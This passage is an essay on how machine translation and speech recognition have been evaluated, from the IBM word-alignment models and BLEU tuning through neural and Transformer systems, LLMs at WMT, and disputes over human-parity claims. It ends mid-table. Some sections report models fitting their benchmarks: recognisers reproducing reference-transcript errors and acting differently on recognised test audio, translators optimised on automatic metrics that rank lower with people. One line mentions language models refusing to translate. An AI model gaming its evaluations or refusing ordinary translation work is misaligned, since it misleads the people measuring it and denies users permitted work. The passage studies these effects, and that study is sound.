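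No continuous series of scores exists for these systems. In a single experiment in ALPAC's report, readers rated the intelligibility of human and machine translations from Russian. ARPA ran a short series of evaluations in the early 1990s, in which people rated translations from French into English on a scale from 0 to 1. In 1993 IBM's Candide, the first statistical system, scored higher than Systran for fluency (0.58 to 0.54) but lower for adequacy, meaning how much of the original content survives (0.67 to 0.74). Neural networks later showed a milder form of the same pattern.

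### Word alignment in the IBM models

Candide grew out of work by Brown and colleagues, who faced the same circular problem as speech researchers matching frames to states. A sentence and its translation don't show which words correspond, and without those links nobody can count how often "house" is translated as "maison".

Their 1993 paper describes five models of increasing complexity. All of them assume that each French word comes from one English word, or from an invisible "null" word if it has no counterpart. A complete set of such links is an alignment. The simplest, Model 1, treats all alignments as equally likely in advance, so for a French sentence of m words

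P(French, alignment | English) = constant × t(f₁ | e₁) × t(f₂ | e₂) × … × t(f_m | e_m)

Here eⱼ is the English word linked to the French word fⱼ, and t(f | e) is the probability of the French word given the English one. The constant depends only on the lengths of the two sentences.

Expectation-maximisation finds the values of t. Suppose the training data consisted of two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". Leaving out the null word, the calculation goes like this:

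| Round | "la" given "the" | "maison" given "the" | "maison" given "house" | "la" given "house" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

"La" and "the" occur together twice, so the first round strengthens the link between them. Once "the" accounts for more of "la", "house" is left to account for "maison", so the program can link those two words without having been given any information about French.

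Model 2 extends Model 1 by taking the positions of words into account. Model 3 adds the number of French words that each English word produces, so that "not" can become "ne … pas". Model 4 lets words that belong together move together. Model 5 corrects Models 3 and 4, which give some probability to impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same position.

### Phrase tables and tuning on BLEU

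Even the best of these models still translated word by word, which fails wherever several words translate as a unit. Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of "Abwasserbehandlungsanlage", one German word for "waste water treatment plant". In the early 2000s researchers therefore moved from words to phrases, and kept the IBM models as a first step. Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu described the standard recipe in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (2003):

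1. Align the words of every sentence pair twice, once in each direction, and combine the two alignments. This allows links from many words to one.
2. Collect every pair of word sequences whose links all stay inside the pair. These pairs make up the phrase table.
3. Give each pair a probability by counting. If an English phrase occurs 100 times in the collected pairs, 60 of them with a certain French phrase, the probability of the French given the English is 0.6.
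4. To translate a new sentence, divide it into phrases from the table, replace each one, try different orders, and use a language model to help choose among the results. A beam search keeps this manageable.

"Phrase" here means any run of words. When Koehn and his co-authors allowed only phrases that formed a grammatical unit, their translations got worse. Allowing phrases longer than three words hardly improved the translations.

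The original Bayes formula multiplies two probabilities. Engineers wanted to include more information, such as the length of the output or the amount of reordering, and to give some of it more weight. Sennrich (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation*, slides from a later lecture with the same main title, writes the statistical method in its mature form. The system picks the translation t of a sentence s with the highest value of

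λ₁h₁(s, t) + λ₂h₂(s, t) + … + λ_M h_M(s, t)

Each h, called a feature, is a number computed from the two sentences, and the matching λ is its weight. This reduces to the Bayes formula when the only two features are the logarithms of the translation and language model probabilities and both weights are 1.

In 2003, Och proposed choosing the feature weights that gave the best BLEU score on a set of sentences set aside for tuning. The system first lists many candidate translations of each sentence. Suppose candidate A scores −2 on the translation feature and −5 on the language model feature, and candidate B scores −3 on both. If the translation weight is fixed at 1 and the language model weight is λ, their totals are −2 − 5λ and −3 − 3λ, so A wins when λ is below 0.5 and B wins when it is above. BLEU can change only at values of λ where two candidates tie, so a program can find all these values,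 compute BLEU for each interval between them, and pick the best λ exactly. It does the same for the other weights, lists new candidates using the new weights, and repeats.

This worked well, and researchers then used BLEU to optimize systems as well as to evaluate them. According to Sennrich, feature engineering became the main direction of research.

### Scores from 2001 to 2014

NIST, which already ran the speech evaluations, started annual translation tests in 2001 with DARPA's support. Most systems translated Arabic and Chinese news into English, and NIST compared each output with four human translations. (Extra references raise BLEU because they offer more sequences to match, so these scores look high beside those from tests with one reference.)

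In NIST's 2005 round, Google had the best Arabic score, 51.3 BLEU, with a language model trained on far more text than its rivals' models. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute came second with 46.6. Systran scored 10.8, but its score isn't directly comparable because the statistical systems had tuned their weights on BLEU and Systran hadn't. Google's best Arabic score was about 43 in 2006. NIST had added rougher text from the web and from broadcasts, so scores from the two years aren't directly comparable either. The speech recognition record has the same defect, since new tests kept raising the error rate.

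The other long series comes from WMT, a workshop that started in 2006 and later became the Conference on Machine Translation. It began with European languages and has used new texts almost every year, so measuring progress requires running old and new systems on the same texts. Yvette Graham and colleagues did this in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014). On one fixed English–German test, the best system of 2007 had a BLEU score of 14.6 and a system from 2014 had 23.6. They also asked people to rate the best translations from 2007 and 2012 on a 100-point scale, and found an average gain of about 10 points across seven language pairs. People therefore saw improvement too, during years when the basic method hardly changed, which means the higher BLEU scores were not just a result of optimizing systems for BLEU.

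### Neural networks replace phrase tables

The clearest record of the next change comes from the University of Edinburgh, which entered different kinds of system in WMT at the same time. Sennrich compares their BLEU scores on a single English–German test set from 2013, and his 2018 slides add another year:

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
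| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 (University of Montréal) |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 |

Syntax-based systems were statistical systems that used grammatical structure, which helps with German, where a verb may be far from its subject. They overtook phrase-based systems in 2015. That year's neural system scored below both, but the 2016 neural system was clearly ahead. The score in the neural column rose 5.8 points between the two years, but the two scores come from different universities. The best score from any type of system rose 2.7 points, still several times the usual yearly gain.

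A neural translator doesn't use the Bayes formula. It models the probability of the translation given the source directly, one word at a time:

P(T | S) = P(y₁ | S) × P(y₂ | y₁, S) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, S)

A neural translation model is a language model that also takes the source sentence as input. The first designs to attract wide attention, in 2014, used two recurrent networks. The encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the decoder generated the translation from that vector. Sennrich traces the idea to a 1987 experiment with a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words. Because the single vector had to hold the whole sentence, however long, quality dropped as sentences grew longer.

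Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues removed that bottleneck with attention. Their encoder keeps one vector hⱼ for every source word. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network gives each source word a score eᵢⱼ for its relevance at that moment. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the vectors:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / [exp(eᵢ₁) + exp(eᵢ₂) + …]

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + …

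Suppose the source is "the black cat", the decoder has produced "le" and the scores for the three source words are 0, 1 and 3. The weights are then 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the decoder receives mostly the vector for "cat", and "chat" becomes the likely next word. Attention does roughly the job of word alignment, but the network learns it along with everything else rather than in a separate step.

Attention alone didn't beat the statistical systems. Much of the remaining improvement came from two additions in the Edinburgh system. One dealt with rare words. Early neural translators had a fixed vocabulary and wrote a placeholder for any other word. Adding a back-up dictionary could make the translation worse. One system with such a dictionary translated "The indoor temperature is very pleasant" into German as a statement about an indoor pool. Edinburgh's system split words into smaller pieces.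 It started from single letters and repeatedly merged the most frequent neighbouring pair, so common words ended up whole and rare ones in parts, such as "temper" and "ature". The decoder could then build words that weren't in its training data. In a test of single networks, this raised BLEU from 22.0 to 22.8 for English–German and from 19.1 to 20.4 for English–Russian, but statistical systems still scored above 24 on both.

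The larger addition was back-translation. A phrase-based system could use any amount of German text for its language model, while a neural one could train only on matched pairs. Edinburgh's group took German text that had no English version, translated it into English by machine, and trained the network to recover the original German. The English was imperfect but the German, which the network had to learn to write, was real. Sennrich gives the effect in one English–German experiment:

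| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Syntax-based statistical system | 24.4 |
| Neural, matched pairs only | 23.6 |
| Neural, plus German text with the source left blank | 24.6 |
| Neural, plus back-translated German text | 26.5 |

When trained on the same matched pairs, the network was 0.8 points worse than the older method. It outperformed the older method once it could also learn from text in one language, as the older method already did. Similarly, in early work on deep networks for speech, a plain network did worse than Gaussian mixtures until its designers added more context and layers.

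Human judges at WMT in 2016 agreed that the neural systems were better. Among entries restricted to the supplied training data, Edinburgh's neural system was the best or tied for best in seven of eight translation directions. For Romanian to English, it ranked above Edinburgh's own phrase-based system even though its BLEU score was lower, at 33.9 against 35.2. Rule-based systems had not quite disappeared. In English to Russian, the judges ranked one from the company PROMT first, although its BLEU score was 22.3 and several rivals scored near 26. BLEU seems to have underrated systems that didn't build their sentences out of stored phrases.

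Fluency improved most. Across four directions into English, judges rated the neural output 13% higher than that of an unnamed online service for fluency, but only 1% higher for adequacy, or how well it conveyed the meaning. Some of the new errors were harder to spot. Given a German sentence about officials of the Fed, the US central bank, reversing cuts, the phrase-based system wrote that "the Fed representatives made these cuts". The neural system correctly said that the officials had reversed the cuts, but called them "FedEx officials". On a test of German words with several meanings, Edinburgh's 2016 network chose the right meaning 83.5% of the time and its 2017 system 87.9%. People given the same isolated sentences were right about 96% of the time.

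### Google Translate and the Transformer

Google announced its own switch to neural translation in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English, and by November had extended it to translation between English and eight other languages. Google advertised an average 60% reduction in translation errors, but the figure came from bilingual raters who scored translations of isolated sentences from 0 to 6 and didn't count errors. For Chinese to English, the old phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60% of the gap between the old one and people. This is a large gain, but simple isolated sentences leave out most of what makes translating a document hard.

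Google's 2016 network was recurrent and so had to process a sentence word by word, with each step waiting for the one before. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, dropped recurrence and kept attention. In their design, the Transformer, every word attends to every other word in the same sentence. The network computes three vectors from each word: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights as in the example above, and takes the weighted average of the values:

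Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax function turns scores into weights that add up to 1, and scaling based on d, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was tired", the vector for "it" can take in information from "animal" in a single step, however many words separate them. The network stacks several layers, each of which performs several such comparisons in parallel. Since averaging ignores word order, the designers add a code for each word's position. In the decoder, each word can attend only to earlier words of the translation and to the source.

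Vaswani and colleagues give BLEU scores on WMT's 2014 test sets:

| System | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 recurrent network | 24.6 | 39.9 |
| Best earlier combination of several networks | 26.4 | 41.3 |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 38.1 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 |

For German, the Transformer beat the best earlier combination of models by two BLEU points and took less computation to train. For French, its margin was half a point, and the smaller base version scored well below the best combination. These scores alone amounted to a good year's progress in translation. The Transformer had a larger effect because it ran efficiently on parallel hardware, which let developers train much bigger networks on much more text.

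### Language models overtake dedicated translators

In his 2016 slides, Sennrich raised the possibility of using a single network to model a sentence and its translation as one long sequence. His reasons against it were that translation does not require the probability of the source sentence, and that the two languages might need different vocabularies or network designs. Large language models nevertheless use this approach. Developers train one Transformer to predict the next token in a very large body of text in many languages, and then to follow instructions. The request to translate, the source text and the translation form one sequence.

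By 2024 these general models were beating systems built for translation. WMT asks professional annotators to mark minor and major errors in each translation and then score it from 0 to 100. It uses statistical tests to sort the systems into clusters. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) covered 11 language pairs and placed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the winning cluster for nine. Tower-70B, a language model that the translation company Unbabel had trained further on translation, was in it for eight, and human translations were in it for seven. The best output in Spanish was close to flawless, while speech was the hardest material to translate.

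The organisers responded by choosing harder texts. For the 2025 round, they filtered documents with a model that predicts how difficult a text is to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how people judged translations of whole documents in 16 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was the best machine system or tied for best in 14 of them. Human translations were in the top-ranked group for six of the 15 pairs that included them.

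A few of the scores show how uneven the results were:

| From English into | Best machine system | Human translation | Online-B, an unnamed online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 92.6 | 67.2 |
| Japanese | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89.2 | 78.0 |
| Estonian | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.1 | 60.2 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 | 51.8 |
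| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 78.5 | 1.7 |

Different annotators scored different rows, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Where a machine scored better than the human translation, it was compared with a single draft commissioned from a professional, which nobody had revised as a publisher would. The annotators may also have preferred the machines' style.

Egyptian Arabic scores fell sharply because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the dialect the task called for. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best machine score was 9.8, and many systems wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the annotators barely agreed with one another, so that score may reflect the rating process more than the quality of the translations.

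Speech was again the hardest material. The best Estonian system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. The organisers had transcribed the recordings with Whisper, so the translators received text containing its errors, although participants could also use the original audio. Kocmi and colleagues also list weaknesses found in separate tests, including unusual spelling, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

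Tuning systems on the evaluation metric, which Och had introduced for BLEU, caused automatic and human rankings to differ in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Tower-70B came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. It had used the same kind of automatic metric to choose among its own candidate translations. In 2025, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in all but one pair but ranked below Gemini when people judged the output. Its developers had used automatic metrics as the reward in training.

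The distinction between general and dedicated systems has since blurred. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as having almost fully moved to large language models. To build the dedicated translator presented in the paper, the company Cohere started from its general model, Command A+, and trained it further on translations that were mostly machine-made. In the most useful step, the model drafted a translation, a second model marked the errors and a third corrected them, for up to ten rounds. Cohere then trained the model to prefer the corrected version to its own draft. Suitable examples were hard to find because even an early version translated more than 90% of the candidate documents without a major error, so Cohere discarded the easy ones.

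For its 2026 round WMT offered up to 20 language pairs. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced additions such as Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, which have few speakers and little text online. People again judged the output, but the scores that developers give for the 2026 texts come from AI judges and are weaker evidence. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's researchers scored general models, their own translation model and commercial services on most of those pairs, with two scoring methods:

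| System | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| iFlytek Translator | 60.3 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek's lead in the first method is suspect because the same model was one of the two judges. In the second method, the top four models are within three points of each other. One of them is Tencent's small translation model, which has only 3 billion parameters active at a time, so specialised training still makes translation of this quality cheaper.

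Both methods show a wide gap between language models and the two commercial services, but the gap doesn't appear for every service or on every test. Kocmi and colleagues give DeepL's newest system 81.4 on the 2026 texts, close to Cohere's 83.6, but give Google Translate 68.2. On an older test, with an older metric, DeepL scored 81.8, Google Translate 80.8 and Cohere's model 80.6. The harder texts may expose weaknesses that the old ones missed, AI judges may favour the output of language models, or both. The paper discloses that Kocmi is also an organiser of the WMT task.

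Rule-based translation remains in limited use. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists a system built from dictionaries and translated rules for Northern Sámi, a language with too little text for other methods to learn from. The programme also includes a set of test sentences for a problem that Systran did not have, in which a language model refuses to translate.

People still produced some of the top-ranked translations in one automatic evaluation in 2026. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the systems in each language pair by an automatic score. Translations that people made by post-editing (correcting an existing draft) came first or second in all six pairs where they were entered, while those that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The post-edited translations may have scored well because they were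 better or only because they were more polished, and only human ratings can settle which.

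## Can scores from different decades be compared?

The tests for speech recognition and machine translation kept changing, which makes scores from different decades hard to compare. Other obstacles are errors in the reference transcripts and translations, developers fitting their systems to well-known tests, and metrics that can favour one family of systems over another. Some of these distortions are too small to matter over twenty years but large enough to change which system ranks first.

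### One system, six error rates

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) summarizes twenty years of work with four word error rates: 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. Only the 2000 and 2015 rates were measured on the same calls. Microsoft's 2011 rate of 16.1% is higher than the 2004 rate, but this doesn't show that speech recognition got worse, because Microsoft used the calls from 2000 and the 2004 evaluation used different ones.

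Two years later, IBM tested a series of networks on six sets of telephone calls. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, give the error rates. The last two columns follow from them:

| Test set | Starting network | Improved network | Fall in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 0.8 | 10% |
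| CallHome, 2000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 1.6 | 11% |
| NIST, 2002 | 12.2% | 10.7% | 1.5 | 12% |
| NIST, 2003 | 11.6% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 12% |
| NIST, 2004 | 11.0% | 10.1% | 0.9 | 8% |
| Development set, 2004 | 10.8% | 9.6% | 1.2 | 11% |

The improved network made nearly twice as many errors on CallHome as on Switchboard, although only the recordings differed. The share of errors it removed varied much less across the test sets, from 8% to 12%. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test, but relative improvements carry over fairly well, at least between sets of telephone calls. IBM included the four sets from 2002 to 2004 because nobody had used them for over a decade, so gains on them couldn't come from years of tuning on the calls from 2000.

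### The human parity claim for speech

A human error rate seems to offer a fixed point for comparing scores that doesn't depend on the history of the tests. For years, researchers cited a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard. Microsoft's researchers traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no published measurement behind it, so they measured the rate themselves for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*.

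Microsoft's researchers added the test recordings to the audio that a commercial vendor transcribed for the company every week, without telling the vendor that these recordings were special. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. The Switchboard half of the test has about 21,400 words, so the system made only about 21 fewer errors there than the transcribers.

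IBM measured human error again, with more care. Three transcribers each spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech, and a fourth, more senior one checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had 5.5% and 10.3%, so by that standard machines were close to people on Switchboard but made about 50% more errors on CallHome. Most of the difference between IBM's and Microsoft's human error rates on CallHome seems to come from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out.

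Microsoft measured human error in routine commercial work and IBM measured it in slow, careful work, so neither figure is a general human error rate. Microsoft's paper also cites older figures from another test, where people disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they transcribed with extreme care and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. A human benchmark can therefore change by a factor of two depending on how much time people get.

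The machines also had an advantage over the transcribers because 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard half also appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. Saon and colleagues regard this overlap as the biggest problem with the test, since their networks were very good at memorising speech patterns from training. It may partly explain why machines did so much better on Switchboard than on CallHome.

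The dispute over the 2016 Switchboard result soon mattered little, because in 2017 Microsoft's next system matched the best human transcriber in IBM's tests, and IBM's 2021 system did even better.

### Errors in the reference transcripts

Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, took the output of IBM's record-setting 2021 system and scored it again. They hired a linguist to check the reference against the audio, with four independent human transcripts as a guide. They also changed several scoring rules. The system's output stayed the same throughout:

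| Scoring | WER of IBM's system |
|---|---|
| Reference and rules as distributed | 4.63% |
| Newer lists of equivalent spellings | 4.39% |
| Corrected reference | 2.72% |
| More flexible matching of contractions | 2.63% |
| "Um", "uh-huh" and similar sounds left out | 2.37% |
| Each conversation scored as one piece | 2.30% |

Most of the corrections concerned contractions. A script had turned every "I'm" in the reference into "I am", whatever the speaker said, and the scoring rules then expanded contractions in the system's output too. One misheard "I'm" could therefore count as two wrong words.

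Correcting the reference transcripts lowered the error rates of six systems by between 1.7 and 2.4 points. Two points would hardly matter for a 1995 system with an error rate of 43%, but they were nearly two-fifths of the error rate of IBM's system. Reference errors can therefore make progress appear to level off. Suppose a system's true error rate halves from 4% to 2%, and a faulty reference adds 1.7 points both times. The published scores fall from 5.7% to 3.7%, an apparent cut of only 35%.

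Revising the scoring rules also changed the order of the systems. Amazon's commercial service had a lower error rate than Microsoft's under the original rules (8.25% against 8.62%) but a higher one under the revised rules (5.01% against 4.50%).

Faria and colleagues also scored human transcription services by the new rules. The best had a WER of 4.33%, nearly twice that of IBM's system. People often leave out stammered or repeated words, and WER counts these omissions as errors. But IBM's system also did better on a measure that ignores omissions. Of the words it wrote, 98.1% were correct, against 97.5% for the best human service. The system had some help, because it received the recordings already cut into utterances and its training data included most of the speakers.

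The 2.3% does not belong at the end of the older Switchboard series because it was scored under new rules. The earlier systems would also have scored better under those rules, but few of their outputs are still available to rescore.

### Models that recognise the test

If a reference transcript leaves out a word that the speaker said, a system scores better by leaving it out too. In August 2026, the voice AI company Hume AI and Hugging Face published a study of whether speech recognisers do this, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026). It describes three experiments on 11 open models, using two public tests, VoxPopuli (recordings from the European Parliament) and LibriSpeech (audiobook readings).

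The first experiment used a list of suspected errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. The list came from comparing the reference with the transcripts of four accurate models and flagging every place where all four agreed with each other but not with the reference. When one of the four was being tested, only the other three were used. This gave 1,113 suspected errors, affecting 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. In a sample that people had also checked, their corrections included 93% of the flagged errors.

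The six models with the lowest word error rates (WER) on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of these errors. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced 10% or fewer.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced spoken numbers with silence. On LibriSpeech, the top models still wrote the missing number in up to about 40% of cases. Several models recovered fewer of the missing numbers in audiobooks recorded after their training had ended. This comparison matters more than the 40% figure because some numbers are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence.

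The third experiment used alternative spellings that sound identical. LibriSpeech's reference transcripts sometimes have "anyone" and sometimes the older "any one". The researchers measured how often each model matched the reference for each spelling, and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always uses one spelling gets 0%, and one that picks at random gets about 50%. Eight of the 11 models scored above 50%, so they must have been using something in the recording besides the words.

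The models' output seems to depend on the sound of the test itself. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, gives the example of a clip that begins "Thank you, Mr President", where the reference transcript omits "Thank you". Six of the 11 models omitted it too. Five omitted it when a synthetic copy of the same speaker's voice read the sentence. Only one did when the voice came from a newer parliamentary recording, and none did with a generic voice, so the models could evidently recognize the words.

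The researchers could also switch the behaviour on and off. When they added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a VoxPopuli clip, five of the models largely stopped reproducing its errors. Adding another VoxPopuli clip instead made no difference. In three models, removing one pattern from the network's internal activity cut the number of reproduced errors by 82% to 92%.

If errors in the reference transcript affect 3% of words, a model that reproduces 30% of those errors instead of 10% lowers its word error rate by about 0.6 points. That is close to the gap between the six leaders and the rest, so it could change a ranking, but it couldn't explain much of a fall from 19.3% to 4.3%.

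The cause is still unclear. Developers might train on data that closely resembles the test, or build many versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Having the same speakers in the training and test sets doesn't seem to be responsible here. In VoxPopuli, 40% of test speakers also appear in the training set, but the leading models reproduced slightly fewer errors for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%).

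The training data of recognisers built on large language models may also have included the test transcripts. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues searched the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, for the books behind LibriSpeech. They found the text of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test utterances, or 62% (*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, 2025). According to Lebryk and colleagues, the measured effect of such leaks on WER is fairly small.

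Researchers have long fitted systems to tests. IBM's researchers acknowledged using the Switchboard test recordings to choose settings for their 4.3% system. Och's method similarly tuned translation systems to the BLEU metric, but on sentences separate from the test set.

### Errors that matter more than others

Even with a perfect reference, WER gives every word the same weight. This was less of a problem when most systems made plenty of errors of every kind, but people now use speech recognition to fill in forms and give instructions to software, where one wrong character in an email address makes it useless.

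Voice Code Bench, a test from the company Besimple AI, measures such failures. It has 300 recordings of workplace speech with 1,482 marked values, such as phone numbers, file paths and web addresses. Hugging Face added it to the Open ASR Leaderboard on 2 December 2026. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compares two models with almost the same WER, near 10%. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 preserved 87.31% of the values and Nvidia's Parakeet preserved 78.81%, so Parakeet lost about two-thirds more values than Whisper.

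The two measures can rank two systems in opposite orders. Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tested 17 systems on the same recordings. AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro had a lower WER than Cartesia's Ink 2 (5.5% versus 9.2%) but preserved fewer of the values (77.1% versus 89.5%). Nearly all the systems got dates and percentages right, but on average they preserved only 46% of web addresses.

Vals AI also tested Whisper large-v3 and found a WER of 5.8%, while Hugging Face found about 10% for the same model on the same recordings. Vals AI's scoring accepts either the spoken or the written form of a value, and Hugging Face's is evidently stricter. The share of values preserved was nearly the same, at 87.2% and 87.31%. So even scores from the same year and test can differ by nearly a factor of two because of how the scorer treats formatting.

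### BLEU's bias between kinds of system

Translation has a worse version of this problem, because its metric, BLEU, treats whole families of systems differently. Suppose the reference is "the minister resigned on Monday after the vote". The translation "the minister stepped down on Monday following the vote" is correct, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. The ungrammatical "the minister resigned on Monday the vote after" scores 61.

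Many such accidents cancel out over a whole test set, but not between systems that choose their words in different ways. Phrase-based systems reuse phrases from human translations, which helps them match a human reference. A rule-based system uses the words its dictionary's editors picked and, like Systran in 2005, has not been tuned on BLEU.

The English–German results from WMT in 2016, which Sennrich reproduces, show the effect. Human judges compared 15 systems. Where they couldn't separate systems reliably, the organisers gave a range of ranks:

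| System | Kind | BLEU | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, neural | Neural | 34.2 | 1 |
| Edinburgh, syntax | Syntax-based | 30.6 | 3 |
| Cambridge | – | 30.6 | 5–10 |
| Online-A | Unnamed online service | 29.9 | 5–10 |
| PROMT | Rule-based | 23.4 | 5–10 |
| Johns Hopkins, syntax | Syntax-based | 26.6 | 11–12 |
| Johns Hopkins, phrases | Phrase-based | 28.3 | 11–12 |
| Edinburgh, phrases | Phrase-based | 28.4 | 13–14 |
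| Online-G | Unnamed online service | 23.8 | 14–15 |

PROMT's rule-based system had the second-lowest BLEU score, but the judges ranked it level with systems that scored about six or seven points higher, and above two phrase-based systems that scored five points higher. But they placed Online-G, which had nearly the same BLEU score as PROMT, at the bottom.

Because of this bias, BLEU exaggerates the gain from replacing rule-based systems with statistical ones, since the rule-based systems were better than their scores. It probably understates the later gain from replacing phrase-based systems with neural ones, since it favoured the phrase-based systems. A rise of five or six BLEU points therefore does not represent the same improvement at each of these two main changes of method.

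### The human parity claim for translation

Human judges avoid BLEU's bias, but their ratings depend on who they are and what they are shown. In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese–English system had reached human parity on the 2017 WMT news test. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations and for human ones. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning, on a slider from 0 to 100. Their scores did not reliably separate Microsoft's best system from professional translators, and they rated the system above non-professional translators.

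The researchers limited their claim to this test and these human translations. But they defined parity as finding no significant difference in ratings, and noisy ratings can hide a real difference, so a less careful experiment is more likely to find parity.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk replied later in 2018. They showed professional translators the machine and human versions side by side and asked which was better, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles:

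| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Preferred human | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | Single sentences | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Which is more accurate? | Whole articles | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 22% | 50% | 29% |

The gap in accuracy between human and machine translations of single sentences was not statistically significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. When the translators judged whole articles, they preferred the human version. If a system gives the same company two different names in neighbouring sentences, neither sentence looks wrong on its own, so only readers of the whole article will notice. The human translations were also ahead on the quality of the English, even in single sentences, but Microsoft hadn't asked about that.

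In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues found a different weakness in the test. Half of its Chinese sentences were translations of English news, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and so easier for a machine to translate back. The researchers asked people to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations, with the sentences in their original order. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations ranked above Microsoft's. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and distinguished more clearly between human and machine translations.

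Both groups then collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They ordered new human translations of the originally Chinese articles from another company and compared them with Microsoft's human translations and with output from Microsoft's and Google's systems. The professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine output. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral re-examined parity and "super-human" results from WMT's 2019 round. With more context and better-qualified judges, only the English–German parity result held up.

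The replies to Microsoft's announcement make a strong case that it was premature. But they don't describe machine translation today, since machines outranked the human translations in most language pairs at WMT in 2025.

### Points, percentages and logarithms

Even a trustworthy pair of scores allows more than one description of the change between them. The Switchboard calls from 2000 give a series on fixed recordings, which here starts with Cambridge's 19.3% and continues with Microsoft's results from 2011 and 2017 and IBM's from 2021:

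| Period | WER | Fall in points | Errors removed | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2011 | 19.3% to 16.1% | 3.2 | 17% | 0.26 |
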